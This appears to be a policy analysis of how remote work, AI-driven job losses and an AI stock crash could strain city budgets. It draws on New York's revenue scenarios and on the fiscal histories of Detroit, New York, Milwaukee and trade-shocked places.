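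Denver has the lowest exposure in the table of four cities but some of the most visible budget trouble. It gets 56 percent of its general revenue from sales tax and only 12 percent from property tax. By 2024 about half the workers in its older business district had come back to the office, and downtown was producing a smaller share of the city's sales tax. Denver announced a $200 million gap for fiscal 2026, put many staff on unpaid leave and laid off 169 workers. Much of the gap came from fast growth in spending on staff and contracts, so remote work was only one cause. Still, a calculation based only on property tax leaves out the sales tax Denver was losing downtown.

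Philadelphia's wage tax also applies to commuters, so remote work can reduce the city's revenue even if no building loses value. At a rate of 3.5 percent, for example, a city would collect $3,500 a year from a commuter who earns $100,000 at a desk downtown. If her employer moved her job to her home in the suburbs, the city would collect nothing. It would lose the same wage tax revenue if AI replaced her, which makes Philadelphia a better guide to AI layoffs than Boston.

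### Testing the doom loop

Gupta and colleagues warned in 2022 that falling office values could start an urban doom loop, in which higher taxes or worse services push values down further. Some feedback of this kind is almost certain, so whether a city faces a doom loop depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose that each 1 percent fall in property values leads, through taxes and services, to a further fall of g percent. If g is less than 1, the total fall is 1/(1 − g) times the original one. For example, if g is 0.3, a 10 percent fall grows to about 14 percent and stops. If g is 1 or more, values keep falling.

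When a city raises its tax rate to replace lost revenue from offices, their values fall further. A building's value can be estimated as its income before property tax divided by the sum of the required yield and the tax rate. An office building that earns $100 before property tax, with a required yield of 6 percent and a tax rate of 2.7 percent (close to Boston's business rate), is worth about $1,149 and pays $31 in tax. If its income falls by 20 percent and the rate stays the same, its value also falls by 20 percent. If the city instead raises the rate until the building pays $31 again, the rate reaches 3.8 percent and the value falls by 29 percent.

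So higher taxes can make a fall in office values almost 50 percent larger, but values still eventually stop falling. This is an extreme case, because a city would normally spread the cost over other property, and some landlords could pass part of the tax on to tenants. On the same assumptions, Wu's proposed multiplier of 1.815 would have lowered office values by about 1 percent.

The feedback through services is harder to measure, and cities have so far shown little sign of it. City tax revenue grew in 2022 and 2023, almost all big cities were gaining residents again by 2024, and urban crime has fallen since the pandemic. Sarah Sullivant, who assesses cities' credit at S&P Global Ratings, told Pew that nobody was calling it a doom loop any more. Van Nieuwerburgh answers that vacancies rose, prices fell and owners struggled to repay their loans, much as he and his coauthors predicted, but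 that city finances have suffered surprisingly little.

Both can be right. The early steps have happened, but most cities have not lost enough revenue to cut services deeply, so nobody knows how many residents deep cuts would drive away. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, has described something like a doom loop in the city's older business district, where empty streets made homelessness and crime worse and drove away more tenants. That loop did not depend on lost tax revenue.

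Tracy Hadden Loh of Brookings thinks state governments are the main danger. She told Pew that cities will run out of money in a "manufactured doom loop" if states do not let them change what they tax. Milwaukee's downtown was doing fairly well in 2023, but the city came close to insolvency that year, mainly because Wisconsin had limited its taxes and cut its aid.

### Whether the losses are small or late

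One explanation for the mild results is that cities have diversified revenue. Offices are only part of commercial property, which provides only part of the property tax, which in turn is only part of a city's revenue, and the tax on homes has grown quickly. The other explanation is that long leases, extended loans and slow assessments have kept the losses out of tax bills so far.

Comparing buildings' sale prices with their assessed values would help to separate these explanations. If offices assessed at $100 million are selling for $60 million, their assessments still have to fall by 40 percent to match the market. Goodman reports that several office buildings in Boston have sold for well below their assessments, which suggests that assessments there will fall further. In New York, the preliminary assessments for fiscal 2027 value the city's property at $1.659 trillion, up 5.4 percent, with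 strong gains for offices, according to CRE Daily's *Property Assessments Climb for NYC FY27 Roll*. Assessments of the city's older buildings may still fall, but gains elsewhere are outweighing the losses.

If tax rates stayed the same, a diversified city would collect about as much revenue as before. Based on the Research Bureau's data, Boston would have raised about $3.34 billion in fiscal 2026 at fiscal 2025 rates, slightly less than the year before. It actually raised about $3.52 billion, so higher rates on homeowners and businesses account for all of the growth.

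Researchers could also compare cities that reassess every year with cities that reassess less often. If the losses are only delayed, cities with annual assessments should lose commercial tax base first, and the others should follow at their next assessments. If cities are diversified, total revenue should hold up in both groups even after assessors record the lower values.

Late reassessment probably matters less for most cities than for Boston or Dallas. Chernick and Reschovsky estimated long-run losses, after property tax bases have adjusted, and still found an average fall in revenue capacity of only 2.9 percent. In the worked example, a city that gets a tenth of its revenue from commercial property tax would lose 2.4 percent of its revenue whether the new assessments came next year or in 2030. A city that gets more than a quarter of its revenue from that tax could use a delay of several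 years to raise other taxes or cut spending gradually, provided it does not treat the delay as a recovery.

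## Forecasts of city revenue under an AI shock

If AI replaced office workers, slow property assessments would delay the fall in a city's property tax revenue. That would give the city little protection, because any income and sales taxes it collects would fall first. Some of the lost wages would become higher profits and share prices, but many cities cannot tax those gains, and a crash in AI companies' shares could erase them.

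### Which taxes fall first

Suppose a firm replaces an analyst who earns $100,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000. The city taxes wages at 3.5 percent, retail sales at 4 percent and business profits at 9 percent. It loses $3,500 a year in wage tax. If she moves away to find work, it also loses $1,000 in sales tax on the $25,000 she used to spend in its shops.

The firm's profit rises by $80,000. If the city could tax all of that, it would collect $7,200, more than the $4,500 it lost. But American states and cities that tax profits often tax only a share equal to the share of the firm's sales made there. If 15 percent of the firm's sales are in the city, the firm owes only $1,080 more, about a quarter of the city's loss. The city would break even only if more than 60 percent of the sales were local. Boston, which has no income tax, would collect nothing from the higher profit.

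The profit may not last either. Price and Suresh (2026) compare two cases in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND. If a few companies control AI, most of the replaced workers' pay becomes business profit. If anyone can buy AI at close to what it costs to run, competitors use it too and cut their prices, so there is little extra profit to tax.

Higher share prices help a city that taxes its residents' incomes, because investors owe tax when they sell at a gain and bankers' bonuses tend to rise with the market. But shareholders live all over the world, so New York would tax only a small part of their gains from the automation of its offices.

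| Tax | When staff began working from home | If AI replaces staff | If AI companies' shares crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax on residents | Held up unless people moved away | Falls within weeks | Falls as bonuses and investment gains shrink |
| Wage tax on commuters | Fell | Falls within weeks | Falls if firms cut jobs |
| Sales tax | Moved away from downtown | Falls as people spend less | Falls in a recession |
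| Tax on business profits | Little direct effect | May rise | Falls sharply |
| Tax on property sales | Fell for offices | Falls if fewer people can buy | Falls quickly |
| Property tax | Fell years later, for offices | Falls years later, for offices and perhaps homes | Falls years later if the slump lasts |

### New York's five scenarios

The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) estimates several of these effects. The office calls it the first local assessment of its kind. It starts from four national scenarios that the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics published in February 2026, each with its own path for growth, jobs and share prices. The office ran each scenario through its models of New York's economy to estimate jobs, wages, Wall Street profits and tax revenue up to 2030.

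The office also added a fifth scenario, AI Shockwave, in which AI replaces well-paid office workers faster than they can find new jobs. It gave this scenario a 5 percent probability and lowered Moody's probability for the baseline from 40 to 35 percent, because AI investment and computing use had grown so fast since January that a deeper disruption seemed slightly more likely. It kept Moody's 25 percent probability for an investment bust because the limits on energy and finance that could cause one remained despite the faster spending.

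The table compares the scenarios. The revenue gaps are sums of the yearly figures in the report.

| Scenario | Probability | US economic growth per year | US share price growth per year | New York private jobs compared with baseline | New York tax revenue compared with baseline, fiscal 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (baseline) | 35% | 2.3% | 5.1% | – | – |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 2.0% | 2.4% | −135,000 in late 2027, level by 2030 | −$8.9 billion |
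| Job Replacement | 20% | 2.0% | 3.7% | −96,000 in 2030 | −$5.5 billion |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 2.9% | 9.0% | +28,000 in 2030 | +$8.2 billion |
| AI Shockwave | 5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | −259,000 in early 2029 | −$14.4 billion |

In the baseline, AI replaces some jobs and improves others gradually. New York adds about 52,000 private jobs a year, and revenue from the taxes in the model grows by 3.1 percent a year.

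In the AI Falls Flat scenario, companies find that they have spent too much on data centres and research. Share prices drop by nearly 35 percent, and the country loses 3.3 million private jobs by the middle of 2027 in a short recession. New York loses 52,500 private jobs in the first year, only 5,000 of them in office-using industries. Wall Street profits fall to $33.1 billion in 2026, $18.5 billion below the baseline, and city revenue drops by $3.4 billion in one year. Most of the damage is gone by 2030.

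The Job Replacement scenario is slower and less dramatic. Firms adopt AI quickly, and the country loses 1.4 million private jobs before employment starts to rise again in late 2028. New York's wages end the period about 2.5 percent below the baseline, and the city's revenue barely grows for three years. Personal income tax falls the most, while taxes on business income hold up because firms earn more on each sale. Wall Street earns about $14 billion more than in the baseline over the five years, but higher profits offset only part of the loss, and the city still ends up $5.5 billion short.

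The bust costs more than the Job Replacement scenario because it lowers profits and wages together. Over the five years, Wall Street earns about $52 billion less than in the baseline. At the worst point, in 2027, the city's total wages are about 5 percent below the baseline, based on the report's growth rates.

The Productivity Boon scenario resembles the internet boom of the late 1990s. In it, New York wages grow by 4.8 percent a year, Wall Street profits reach about $71 billion, and the city collects more from every tax in the model.

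In AI Shockwave, the country loses 5.4 million private jobs by mid-2028, nearly 2 million of them in office-using industries. New York's private employers cut about 123,000 jobs over 2027 and 2028. Including the jobs the city would have gained in the baseline, the shortfall is 259,000, or about 6 percent of private jobs. By the end of 2030 the city still has 145,000 fewer office-using jobs than in the baseline, and wages are about 7 percent lower. Revenue falls further, to almost 11 percent below the baseline in fiscal 2029, probably because the people who lose their jobs pay more tax than most and because Wall Street profits also fall.

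### Why the average looks harmless

Multiplying each scenario's revenue gap by its probability gives an average loss of about $2.8 billion over five years:

0.25 × (−8.9) + 0.20 × (−5.5) + 0.15 × 8.2 + 0.05 × (−14.4) = −2.8

The average loss across the scenarios is only 1.2 percent of what the modelled taxes raise in the baseline, but no single scenario leads to a loss of that size. The chance of losing money is 50 percent, and the average loss in those cases is $8.1 billion. The overall average is much smaller because it includes the baseline and subtracts the gains from a boom. A city that planned for the average would hardly change its budget, and it could not spend those gains if the boom never came.

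The loss also varies from year to year. This table shows the gap in each fiscal year, which in New York runs from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Baseline revenue, $ billion | AI Falls Flat | Job Replacement | Productivity Boon | AI Shockwave | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 43.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2027 | 44.2 | −4.2 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2028 | 45.2 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
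| 2029 | 46.9 | −1.2 | −2.1 | +2.4 | −5.0 | −0.6 |
| 2030 | 49.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | +2.4 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

New York has to balance its budget every year, so its worst single year matters more than the five-year total. The bust cuts modelled revenue by 9.5 percent in fiscal 2027, almost as much as the Shockwave does in fiscal 2029, and it is five times as likely. The Shockwave's total losses are larger because they persist. Its five-year shortfall is about twice the $7.2 billion that the city expected to hold in its two main reserve funds in mid-2026.

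Totals that stop in 2030 understate the revenue lost under the Job Replacement scenario, because its yearly gap is still growing then, while the gap from the bust has almost closed. If both gaps stayed at their 2030 size, Job Replacement would have cost the city more in total than the bust by fiscal 2033.

### Testing the New York forecast

The probabilities are judgments, and the average loss depends heavily on them. If the chance of AI Shockwave were raised to 20 percent and the chance of the baseline lowered to 20 percent, the average loss would rise from $2.8 billion to $5.0 billion. Nothing in the report rules out those probabilities. It is hard to justify giving AI Shockwave a 5 percent chance rather than 2 or 15 percent, because nothing like it has happened before.

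The worst case, the Shockwave, is also milder than some other scenarios. The Comptroller's office says it is far less severe than the collapse described in a widely read note by Citrini Research, an investment research firm. In the Shockwave, the country loses about 4 percent of its private jobs, while Price and Suresh study a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

The model covers taxes on personal income, business income, sales and property transactions. It leaves out the property tax because that tax responds to the economy with a delay. The included taxes bring in about $43.6 billion of the city's $84.4 billion in tax revenue, and most of the remaining $41 billion is property tax. The omission makes little difference in the first two years but could matter a good deal by 2029. At Newmark's national average of 192 square feet per worker, 145,000 fewer office jobs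 would reduce demand for space by 28 million square feet, nearly as much as tenants leased in Manhattan in 2025. If offices supplied a fifth of the $41 billion and lost a fifth of their assessed value, the city would lose another $1.6 billion a year at an unchanged tax rate, just as its income tax revenue was starting to recover.

A more basic limitation is that the model leaves New York's long-run advantage over other places intact. Even in the AI Shockwave scenario, office-using industries add 20,600 jobs in 2030, slightly more than in the baseline. The city loses workers and then goes back to growing as before. If Goff is right that AI weakens the learning that large cities provide, the city would not return to its earlier growth. A fall of 0.01 in the city-size elasticity would lower wages in a city of 10 million by about 4.5 percent relative to one of 100,000. This loss would be permanent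 and almost two-thirds as large as the wage gap in the Shockwave scenario.

### The autumn of 2026 and the bust scenario

New York's economy has so far not followed the report's timetable for AI Falls Flat, which would have put the city in the middle of its worst fiscal year now. By July, record profits at the largest banks had brought the city billions of dollars in extra tax (Nahmias 2026, *Wall Street's record profits boost NYC tax revenues*). By mid-October, New York State had collected $7.3 billion more than it projected (Clark 2026, *NY raised $7 billion more in taxes than projected*). The state then raised its tax revenue forecast for the year by $8.1 billion and cut its expected budget gap for the next year from $6.4 billion to $2.9 billion (*New York raises tax revenue forecast by $8.1 billion*, 2026).

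Share prices have begun to move toward the bust scenario. *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April* (Sisney, 2026) reports that in one week in November the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 8.6 percent and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, fell by 10 percent. Both had regained about half of their losses by 24 November. The scenario assumes a fall of nearly 35 percent, which would take the S&P 500 from its 13 November level to about 4,900, well below its level two years ago.

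Strong tax revenue in the summer is little reassurance, because a fall in share prices takes months to reduce a city's revenue. Banks pay most of their bonuses early in the following year, and many investors settle the tax on their gains in April. A crash that began now would therefore reduce revenue most in the second half of fiscal 2027 and in fiscal 2028, about a year later than in the report. It would also start from higher profits, so revenue would have further to fall. In *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here* (2026), Comptroller Mark Levine similarly argues that a collapse in AI companies' value could badly hurt New York even if the technology kept improving.

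Of the five scenarios, the first year of Job Replacement looks most like what has happened. In that scenario, New York loses 13,600 private jobs in 2026 while Wall Street earns more than in the baseline. In September, Levine wrote that the city's job growth had stopped without a significant rise in layoffs. Hiring can stall for many other reasons, though, and tax revenue can't yet show which scenario is happening. In fiscal 2026, revenue is between $43.4 billion and $43.7 billion in all five scenarios, and in fiscal 2027, revenue under Job Replacement is only $0.1 billion below the baseline.

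The extra revenue has left little spare money in the city's budget. Spending is growing faster than revenue, according to BKReader's *NYC Comptroller Releases FY 2026 Financial Report*.

### California and San Francisco

California's budget analysts have modelled a stock market crash but not AI replacing workers. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, describes the AI boom in shares as an apparent bubble. Its main forecast deliberately assumes less revenue than recent tax collections suggest. In its alternative scenario, shares peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that by fiscal 2028–29 the state would be short $15 billion a year in the main forecast and $35 billion a year after a crash.

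The difference of $20 billion a year is a better measure of the crash than the $35 billion, because most of the rest comes from spending that the state has already promised. Neither figure is directly comparable with New York's $8.9 billion, which covers lost revenue from some taxes over five years. In May, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) had warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

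State officials were more relaxed. The State of California's *May Revision* noted that investors' realised gains had reached 8 percent of all personal income, a level the state had seen only three times in 30 years, each time before a large fall in share prices. Its forecast nevertheless assumed that the market would grow more slowly, without a significant correction. Sisney calculates that taxes have run $7.7 billion ahead of that forecast since April. If that pace continued to mid-2028, revenue would be about $30 billion ahead over three budget years, compared with $11 billion in the Legislative Analyst's main forecast.

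If state revenue crashed, cities would face cuts in state aid. City budget slides presented with Egan's *San Francisco Economic Update* (2025) list a stock market correction that lowers state income tax revenue among the risks to San Francisco's forecast.

San Francisco has attracted a lot of AI money without the jobs that usually come with it. In an August talk, *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*, the city's chief economist, Egan (2026), compared the present boom with two earlier ones.

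| | 1997–2000 | 2011–2013 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, in 2025 dollars | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in San Francisco technology jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all San Francisco jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Egan gives two main reasons. AI companies employ fewer people than earlier technology firms did, and the rest of the city's technology industry has shrunk at the same time, probably in part because of AI. Job growth returned in the year to June 2026, but so far the boom has shown up mainly in rents.

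The city's finances have improved. Goncher, Kittler and Wagner (2026), in *Budget Outlook Update*, project smaller shortfalls through fiscal 2029–30 than they did in December 2025. Mission Local (2026) reports that taxes on hotels, sales and property transactions have exceeded the city's expectations by more than enough to offset lower property tax. Lower pension contributions and higher hospital income also helped. Taxes on property transactions are among the first to fall when investors lose money, so a crash could quickly reverse part of this improvement.

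### How the same shock would reach other cities

The New York results depend on what New York taxes. Philadelphia taxes all wages at nearly the same rate, so a 7 percent fall in wages would cut its wage tax revenue by about 7 percent, without the extra loss New York suffers when its best-paid residents lose work. In Denver, where sales tax supplies 56 percent of general revenue, a 5 percent fall in taxable spending would cost the city 2.8 percent of that revenue. Boston's losses would mostly come several years after the shock, and by then the city might be recovering or the damage might have spread to home values.

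The effect on a city's revenue also depends on whom and what it can tax. Federal law bars Washington, D.C., from taxing the income of nonresidents, so the city would lose income tax if AI replaced a lawyer who lived there, but not one who commuted from Virginia. Seattle taxes large employers on the pay of their highly paid staff, the group that AI would hit hardest in the Shockwave. London has no local income tax, so job losses there would affect its councils' budgets mainly through national grants and, some years later, property taxes.

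### When the national government loses revenue

Cities that live on grants depend on what happens to national revenue. Economists disagree about its direction because AI could make the economy larger while moving income from workers to owners of capital, who generally pay lower tax rates. A simple formula shows how these two effects compete:

R = Y × (s × t_L + (1 − s) × t_K)

Revenue depends on national income, the share of it that goes to workers, and the average tax rates on income from work and from capital. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, and the tax rate is 25 percent on income from work and 12 percent on income from capital. If AI raises national income by 5 percent and tax rates stay the same, revenue falls only if the workers' share drops below about 53 percent.

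The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, uses a similar model. ITIF (2026) considers a lasting fall in tax revenue highly unlikely because most displaced workers will find other jobs. The argument holds if AI makes the economy larger, but in *New York's AI Shockwave*, national output is about 4 percent below the baseline by 2030, so revenue would fall even if workers kept the same share of income. Their share also drops by 1.5 percentage points.

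*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, in 2030, even as workers' share of income falls. Slow AI growth would change revenue very little. The federal deficit that year is likely to be about ten times as large as that maximum gain, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower average tax rates and higher interest rates could offset more than half of that reduction.

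Price and Suresh are more pessimistic. They note that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes, and calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on work. Even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, they expect a revenue shock as large as a recession would cause. The 84 percent figure somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, because individual income tax also covers dividends and gains on shares. The highest earners pay much of that tax and receive a good deal of their income in those forms.

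Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and up to 15 percent lower in the worst. After subtracting the cost of modest support for displaced workers, the worst result is a 28 percent fall in revenue.

If grants supplied two-thirds of a city's income and the national government cut them by 15 percent, the city would lose 10 percent of its income. That is about the share of modelled taxes that New York loses in its worst year, and the grant-funded city could lose it even if no local firm replaced workers with AI. However, a national government can borrow to maintain grants in a bad year, whereas New York cannot borrow to cover its own operating budget. This protects cities only as long as parliament is willing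 to keep borrowing, and support for displaced workers would draw on the same money as city grants.

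## Cities that lost their main industry or ran out of money

Several American cities have already lost their best-paid work for good, so their histories can show long-term effects that forecasts ending in 2030 cannot. *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2005) lists eight large cities that lost population in every decade from 1950 to 2000: Baltimore, Buffalo, Cleveland, Detroit, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, St. Louis and Washington. Only Detroit went bankrupt. Cleveland defaulted on bank loans in 1978, and state or federal boards supervised the finances of Philadelphia, Washington, Buffalo and Pittsburgh for years. Baltimore and St. Louis avoided all three. Long decline made fiscal distress likely, but its severity depended on other factors.

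### Missed payments, control boards and bankruptcy

A city is in fiscal distress when its own revenue no longer covers its normal services and debts. At first the city puts off paying into its pension fund, spends its reserves or borrows to pay salaries, and these signs are easy to miss. When lenders will no longer lend to it, the state may appoint a manager or a control board with power over the city's budget, contracts and borrowing.

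Cities file for bankruptcy only as a last resort, if at all. A court can make a bankrupt company sell everything and close, but a city has to keep running, so Chapter 9 of the US bankruptcy code stops creditors from suing while the city works out a plan to pay them less. To qualify, a city needs its state's specific permission. It must also be insolvent, want to adjust its debts, and have negotiated with its creditors in good faith, unless negotiation was impracticable.

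Judge Steven Rhodes of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied the tests for bankruptcy eligibility to Detroit in his *Opinion Regarding Eligibility* (2013). He found that the city had not negotiated in good faith, but that it didn't have to, because talks were impracticable with over 100,000 creditors. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he counted the collapse of city services, along with unpaid bills, as evidence of insolvency. He also ruled that a bankrupt city could cut its pensions even though Michigan's constitution protects them.

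The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and towns, and only a few dozen have filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 9 since the 1950s. Some states never allow a filing, and others prefer to step in early. Bankruptcy counts therefore miss most of the harm, because a city can cut services for years without filing.

### Detroit

In 1950 Detroit had 1.85 million people and built half the world's cars. By the end of 2012 it had 685,000 people, 63 percent fewer, according to the City of Detroit's *Proposal for Creditors* (2013). The number of residents with jobs had fallen by more than half since 1970.

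Every large source of revenue except casino taxes was shrinking. Income tax revenue had dropped by about 30 percent since 2002, mainly because of unemployment. Property tax revenue had dropped by about 20 percent in five years because property values fell and fewer owners paid. The city collected 77 percent of the property tax due in 2008 and 68 percent in 2011. State aid, which depends partly on population, had fallen by 48 percent since 2002.

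Detroit could not raise its tax rates because they were already at or near the legal maximum. Its residents paid $1,207 each in city taxes, about 8 percent of their average income of $15,261. In the suburb of Livonia, residents paid less than 2 percent of an average income twice as large.

Detroit cut services. By 2013 about 40 percent of its street lights did not work, and the rest were spread over streets laid out for almost three times as many people as lived there. The police took an average of 58 minutes to reach the most urgent calls. The city had also closed 210 of its 317 parks in a single year.

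Detroit found it much harder to cut its debts, which the city put at $18 billion, about $26,000 per resident. The table breaks down the $11.9 billion not backed by collateral.

| Unsecured debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retirees' health care and other benefits | $5.70 billion |
| Shortfall in the pension funds | $3.50 billion |
| Money borrowed to put into the pension funds | $1.43 billion |
| Interest-rate contracts tied to that borrowing | $0.35 billion |
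| General bonds | $0.65 billion |
| Other | $0.30 billion |

About 92 percent of this debt was for retirees. The pension funds' own actuary estimated their shortfall at less than $1 billion, assuming that investments would earn about 8 percent a year. Rhodes did not settle that dispute, but even with the lower figure, the retirees' share would be about 90 percent.

A shrinking city still owes benefits to the people it employed when it was larger. Suppose a city raises $100 million and spends $20 million on pensions and debt. If its revenue falls by 30 percent and those payments stay the same, the money left for services falls by 37.5 percent, from $80 million to $50 million. In Detroit, pensions and other old obligations took 38.6 percent of revenue in 2012, and the city expected them to take 64.5 percent by 2017.

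Detroit also lost money on a bet that interest rates would rise. In 2005 and 2006 it borrowed $1.4 billion for its pension funds and signed contracts with banks under which it would gain if rates rose and lose if they fell. Rates plunged in 2008, and the city came to expect losses of about $45 million a year for ten years. In 2009 it pledged casino taxes to the banks so that they would not demand a large immediate payment. Michigan put an emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, in charge of the city in March 2013. In June the city missed a payment of about $40 million on the pension borrowing, and in July Orr filed for bankruptcy.

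The Detroit Free Press examined five decades of the city's finances and put much of the blame for its bankruptcy on its leaders. According to the Pew Research Center's (2013) summary, they failed to cut the payroll as the population fell in the 1960s and 1970s, and later paid out $1 billion in pension bonuses. The newspaper also found that Coleman Young, mayor from 1974 to 1994, was one of the city's most austere leaders, according to the Online Journalism Awards. This suggests that careful budgeting delayed the bankruptcy. The pension deal is only about 15 percent of the unsecured debt, so it probably hastened the bankruptcy more than it caused it.

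### New York in 1975

New York came close to bankruptcy even though its economy was much larger and more varied. Factory jobs in the city fell from just over 1 million in 1950 to 544,000 in 1976, according to another essay in Vital City. Clothing makers cut more than half their jobs. Murders rose from 634 in 1965 to 1,680 in 1973.

Taxes rose over the same years. The top state income tax rate went from 7 percent in 1957 to 15 percent by 1973. The city had no income tax in 1957, and by 1973 its top rate was 3.5 percent. This does not prove that taxes drove the jobs away, because factories were leaving most old northern cities. According to the essay, a stronger economy could probably have paid for the ambitions of John Lindsay, mayor until 1973.

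New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis came from borrowing. The city had been covering part of its running costs with short-term loans, and that year the banks stopped lending. New York State set up the Municipal Assistance Corporation, under the banker Felix Rohatyn, to borrow on the city's behalf, and a control board to supervise its budget. The city laid off thousands of workers and ended free tuition at its public university.

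The essay counts more than 1 million workers in four of New York's office-based sectors, plus 370,000 in finance and insurance, so offices now employ more people than factories did in 1950. The city lost about 18,000 factory jobs a year for 26 years. In the Comptroller's AI Shockwave scenario, private employers cut about 123,000 jobs in two years before growth resumes. Because the factory losses were smaller in any one year than those in the scenario, the city was tempted to borrow until they ended, but they continued. The city now has to balance its budget every year, so a similar decline would lead to higher taxes or worse services much sooner.

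### Milwaukee in 2023

Milwaukee is a former manufacturing city that has lost population for six decades. Goodman traces its 2023 budget crisis mainly to the state of Wisconsin, which did not let the city tax sales or incomes. Empty offices had little to do with the crisis. The number of downtown residents had grown by 21 percent since 2010, and large employers were still moving there.

State aid supplied more than two-fifths of Milwaukee's general revenue in 2000. Between 1998 and 2018, Wisconsin cut its aid to local governments by 41 percent after inflation. Cities raised property taxes to make up for the cuts, and after a backlash the state limited those taxes.

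Milwaukee held its spending flat and drew on its reserves. By 2023 the reserves were running out, and pension costs were about to jump. Mayor Cavalier Johnson warned that the city would face insolvency once federal pandemic aid ended. The city expected to lay off hundreds of police officers and firefighters.

A city can run out of money without a recession or any loss of property value. If its costs grow by 3 percent a year and its revenue by 1 percent, a balanced budget turns into a gap of 18 percent of costs in ten years (1 − 1.01^10 / 1.03^10).

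Wisconsin and Milwaukee settled on a law known as Act 12, which raised state aid and let the city levy a sales tax, but required it to spend much of the new money on pensions and public safety. The city still has a deficit, and its comptroller, Bill Christianson, expects that the state will have to act again within ten years.

Under Milwaukee's old tax system, the city could raise its property tax rate when values fell, up to the state limit, so a recession hardly reduced its revenue. But a boom hardly raised revenue either. If AI made a city with such limits richer, its government would collect little of the gain.

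### Why house prices fall before people leave

Glaeser and Gyourko argue that cities decline slowly because houses outlast jobs, as they did in Detroit. When demand to live in a city grows, builders put up homes as long as the price covers their costs, so the population grows more than prices do. When demand falls, the homes remain, and prices drop until they are low enough to make up for poor wages, so most homes stay occupied. But once a house is worth less than it would cost to build, its owner has no reason to replace it when it burns down or decays, and the population shrinks over decades.

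Glaeser and Gyourko studied 321 American cities in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Among shrinking cities, each extra 1 percent of population lost in a decade was associated with a further 1.8 percent fall in real house prices. Among growing cities, each extra 1 percent gained was associated with a rise of only 0.23 percent. Decline also lasted longer than growth. A city that lost an extra 1 percent of its people in one decade tended to lose about another 1 percent in the next, while less than half of any extra growth carried over.

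The study covers prices, not taxes, but the effect on a tax base can be calculated. House prices in a city that has lost 10 percent of its people would be about 18 percent lower than in one whose population has not changed. If all the shrinking city's homes were still standing, its residential tax base would be 18 percent smaller in total and 9 percent smaller per resident. If a tenth of the homes had gone too, the base would be 26 percent smaller in total and 18 percent smaller per resident. The city would still have the same streets to light and pipes to repair.

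Skilled people tend to leave first. Cities that lost more of their population did worse at keeping or attracting college graduates. This link disappeared when Glaeser and Gyourko adjusted for house prices, which fits their view that cheap housing draws people with weaker job prospects. These cities then have more residents who need their services and fewer who pay much tax.

Expensive cities would probably decline differently from cities where housing is cheap. In 1980 and 1990, at least two-thirds of single-family homes in Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, were worth less than they would cost to build, compared with well under a tenth in Los Angeles and San Diego. San Francisco's homes also sell for far more than they cost to build, so owners would keep repairing them even after a large fall in prices. The city could lose a lot of property tax revenue without the widespread abandonment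 seen in Detroit, which had about 78,000 abandoned buildings.

### What import competition did to local budgets

*Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) measures how much job losses hurt ordinary local governments. The histories of Detroit, New York and Milwaukee cannot show this because those cities had unusual debts, politics or state laws. The paper uses the surge in American imports from China, from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. The surge hurt places that made similar goods, such as Providence, Rhode Island, which produced toys and costume jewellery, but barely affected Orlando, which depends on tourism.

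They estimated the exposure of 722 commuting zones to Chinese imports based on each zone's initial industries, then compared changes in local finances between 1990 and 2007. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would help local makers too. To keep this demand from distorting the results, they predicted each zone's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries.

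In a draft, Feler and Senses estimate the effect over ten years of an additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, roughly the difference between a heavily exposed zone and a lightly exposed one.

| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed places |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median home value | −5.4% |
| Revenue that local governments raise themselves, per resident | −2.9% |
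| Total local revenue, per resident | −1.9% |
| Spending on public welfare, per resident | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing, per resident | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport, per resident | −2.4% |
| Spending on education, per resident | −0.9% |
| Spending on public safety, per resident | no clear change |
| Property crime rate | +3.5% |

Home values fell by more than three times as much as incomes, while population did not change detectably, as the theory of durable housing predicts. The deepest cuts were to services that poorer people use, even as poverty was rising. On average, state and federal aid did not make up for the lost revenue, and it fell where the rest of the state was also hurt by import competition.

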